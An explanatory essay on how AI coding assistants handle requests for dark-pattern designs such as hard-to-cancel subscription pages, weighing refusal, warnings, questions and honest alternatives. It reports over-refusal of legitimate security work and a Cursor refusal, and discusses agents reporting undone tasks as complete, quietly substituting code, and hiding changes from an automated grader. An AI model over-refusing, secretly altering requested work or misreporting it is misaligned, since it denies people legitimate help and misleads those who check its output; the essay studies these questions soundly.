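Mistaken refusals affect some people more than others. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 messages sent to AI models in a competition where students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every message had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use. The models are from 2024, so the overall rate is out of date.

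The models refused 30.5% of messages containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The highest refusal rate, 43.8%, was for requests to make systems harder to attack. A message's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than the presence of particular words, so the models weren't simply matching keywords. They seem to have reacted to how close a message was to a harmful topic, which affects defenders because they have to discuss attacks.

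People who work against dark patterns have the same problem. A lecturer, an auditor or a developer who wants to remove a confirmshaming link has to describe the pattern, so an assistant that refuses based on the topic could turn them away. It could still help a dishonest shop owner who asks for a ten-minute timer without explaining what it is for.

### What a mistaken refusal costs

If each mistaken refusal wastes ten minutes of a developer's time, worth $15, the 49 in the example cost $735. To offset that, each of the 18 correct refusals has to prevent about $41 of harm. If a page would do $6,200 of harm, refusing to write it has to lower the probability that it is deployed by about 0.007. With Haiku 5.5's error rates, the required reduction falls to about 0.0016.

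The triviality argument also limits how large this burden can be, because a refusal that a developer can get around in minutes does little to hold up honest work. The burden is greatest for novices who know only one tool, and they are also the people a refusal is most likely to stop from building dark patterns.

Ten minutes may be too low if the refusal comes in the middle of a job. TechSpot describes a developer who was building a racing game with the coding assistant Cursor. After about 800 lines, it refused to write the code for skid marks, on the grounds that the developer should learn to do it. The refusal had nothing to do with harm, and other Cursor users found it as strange as the developer did.

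Coding agents raise a more serious problem. Campbell and colleagues warn that when a model refuses an agent's request, the agent may not rephrase it as a person would, and could leave the task undone but report it as complete. They did not test this. On a subscription site, the undone task might be the cancellation page, and subscribers would be worse off without one than with a cancellation process that had five screens and a grey link.

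### Five answers to the same request

An assistant has options besides refusing and complying. A developer who asks for the cancellation page with five screens and a small grey link may not know that this is a problem, may be undecided, or may be determined to have it. The effects in the table are inferences, not experimental results.

| Response | Did not know | Undecided | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
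| Comply silently | Deploys the page and learns nothing | Probably deploys it, since nobody objected | Deploys it |
| Comply with a warning | May fix the page, if they read the warning and know how | May hesitate, but has the page ready to use | Ignores the warning |
| Ask about the purpose | May realise that something is wrong | Has to justify the design, and may drop it | Invents a reason |
| Offer an honest design | Probably uses it | Often uses it, because it is ready | Asks again, or adds the screens by hand |
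| Refuse openly | Learns of the problem but has no page | May give up or go elsewhere | Goes elsewhere |

No response is likely to stop the determined developer for long. The choice of response matters most for the other two developers, and an assistant usually can't tell which of the three it is dealing with.

### Do warnings change what developers do?

A mistaken warning wastes much less of a developer's time than a mistaken refusal. If reading a warning takes ten seconds, 49 mistaken warnings waste about eight minutes in total, while 49 mistaken refusals waste about eight hours. An assistant can therefore warn a developer on much weaker suspicion than it would need to refuse. But if it warns too often, developers may stop reading the warnings, as many people have with cookie banners.

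Even if security warnings in coding tools work, that is weak evidence that warnings about dark patterns would work, because the incentives differ. A developer who ignores a security warning may end up with a hacked website, but one who ignores a dark-pattern warning may earn more money.

A warning probably works better if it mentions a real penalty, as the history of cookie banners suggests. For example, the assistant could name the American law that requires a simple way to stop recurring charges.

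Some developers would need more than a warning. If the assistant writes the five screens and adds a warning, a novice may not know how to remove four of them. In an automated pipeline, there may be nobody to read the warning.

Lin proposes building such warnings into tools like Cursor to flag a dark pattern while the developer is still working on the page, but has not tested whether developers would act on them.

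### Is it better to ask first?

If an assistant asks why a developer wants something, determined developers can lie, and honest ones may not benefit from telling the truth. In the cyber-defence competition, models refused 21.8% of messages that mentioned the sender's authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. The messages that mentioned authority may have concerned riskier tasks, so the researchers also reworded refused messages to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may have come from trying again.

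Some newer models may make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

Questions about facts are more useful than questions about motives, because the assistant can put the answers into the code. If it asks when the sale ends, an honest developer types a date and gets a working timer. A dishonest developer can invent a date, but the timer will still stop then instead of restarting for every visitor. The assistant can also ask where the shop keeps its stock records and write a message that reads the number from them. Such questions help less with the cancellation page, because no fact about the business would make a hidden link honest.

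### Offering an honest design

An honest cancellation page can still help the business keep subscribers. It could be a single screen with a discount offer, an option to pause the membership, and a cancel button as easy to see as the discount. To count as safe on Lin's severity scale, a page has to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

This approach resembles "safe completions", which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as answers that meet a person's underlying need without supplying the harmful details. That is difficult when the person is asking for the harmful details themselves, as with a recipe for poison. It is easier for a cancellation page, because the billing connection, the discount and the layout can all stay.

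Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and examined the responses that did not comply. In 55% of these, the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied a useful alternative. The difference matters to a developer in a hurry, who can publish a finished page straight away but has to send another message to take up an offer. The models supplied alternatives least often for requests about sexual and violent crimes, so they might do so more often for web pages.

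An alternative can still contain the harmful part. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave closely related practical details. Similarly, an assistant might refuse to write a fake countdown, then suggest a "session timer" that restarts on every visit, with the label left blank. Fable 5.1 did better in tests on social media campaigns, where it helped with the ordinary messages but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

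An honest page may have more effect on an undecided developer than a refusal, because it removes the need to look elsewhere. It probably has little effect on a determined developer, who can easily turn one screen into five.

### How to word a refusal

Current refusals tend to be blunt. In the study by Li and colleagues, 90% of refusals included an outright statement that the model would not help. About 70% included an ethical reason, 23% included no reason, and 6% referred to the AI company's rules. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 4% or fewer of those from their early 2026 models.

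A blunt refusal seems reasonable when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but when someone asks for a countdown timer, the assistant often doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Telling an honest shopkeeper that the request is unethical is insulting and false. Li and colleagues did not measure how people react to refusals, but they cite research in which people found short denials more frustrating and less useful than answers that explained the problem or suggested an alternative.

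A refusal is better when the assistant names the specific problem and a way to fix it. For example, the assistant could decline to write a countdown clock that restarts on every visit and offer one that counts down to a fixed date. An honest developer can then supply the date, and one who didn't know the restarting clock was a problem learns that it is. A long explanation of the ethics of persuasion would add little for either.

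### Why quiet substitution is worse than refusing

Besides the five responses in the table, an assistant could quietly write something other than what the developer asked for. Li and colleagues mention this as one way models fail to comply. If the developer asks for five screens and a grey link, the assistant might write one screen with a clear cancel button and report that it followed the instructions. Subscribers benefit if the page goes online, so this can seem like a clever way to protect them.

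The main problem with quietly weakening the code is that an honest developer can't correct a mistake they don't know about. After an open refusal, a researcher can explain that the page is for an experiment or use another tool. But if the model had quietly weakened the hidden fees in *SusBench* and nobody had noticed, *SusBench* would have overstated how well people resist them. That would be worse than no study, because regulators and designers might rely on it.

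Quiet substitution also makes the rest of the assistant's work less trustworthy. A developer who discovers one secret change has to wonder whether there are others, including in the code that handles payments. They would have to check everything the assistant wrote, as Mehta and colleagues did with their unreliable model.

It would also rarely stop the people it is meant to stop. A determined developer will notice that four screens are missing. Novices and people who leave the work to an agent are the most likely to miss the change, and many of them have done nothing wrong.

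Quiet substitution also deceives the developer, which is inconsistent with objecting to dark patterns because they deceive users. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), an explicit refusal was the most transparent response that programming assistants gave when asked for something they could not do, though their stated reasons were not always correct. If an assistant refuses to write a countdown by claiming that it can't, the developer knows it has refused but is misled about the reason.

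Models don't always disclose their changes to code. Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked its models to summarise the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Developers therefore probably can't take disclosure for granted yet, although these changes were meant to pass a test, not to protect end users.

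None of this applies when an assistant leaves out a dark pattern that nobody requested, because the developer still receives what they asked for.

### Do honest designs cost sales?

An honest alternative is less attractive to a business if it earns much less. Lin argues that clear design can produce strong sales and build loyalty, but offers no sales figures. Lin also cites research showing that deceptive designs frustrate people and damage trust in a brand. Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment showed that dark patterns sell more in the short term. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Koh and Seah in which deceptive countdowns and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people.

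The difference in income is probably smaller than the difference in sign-ups, because people who never wanted a subscription are likely to leave sooner. Suppose 1,000 people see a sign-up page for a subscription that costs $15 a month, and join at the rates Luguri and Strahilevitz found. Subscribers who want it stay for a year and pay $180, and the others pay $43 before leaving.

| | Honest page | Mild dark patterns |
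|---|---|---|
| Willing subscribers | 113 | 113 |
| Unwilling subscribers | 0 | 145 |
| Income from willing subscribers | $20,340 | $20,340 |
| Income from unwilling subscribers | $0 | $6,235 |
| Total income | $20,340 | $26,575 |

In this example, the honest page earns 23% less. Refunds, complaints and lost goodwill would narrow the gap. The dark patterns would no longer earn more if they also drove away 35 of the 113 willing subscribers, but that may not happen, since mild dark patterns caused little backlash in the experiment. An honest design probably costs many businesses money, so an assistant shouldn't promise that it won't.

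The $6,235 that the business would lose by using an honest design is money that unwilling subscribers would otherwise lose. It would be odd to count this against the honest design, because preventing that loss to subscribers is the reason for using one.

Sales that an assistant prevents by mistake are different, because both the shop and the customer wanted them. If a discount really does end at midnight and the assistant leaves out the countdown, some customers who wanted the discount will miss it, and the shop will lose those sales.
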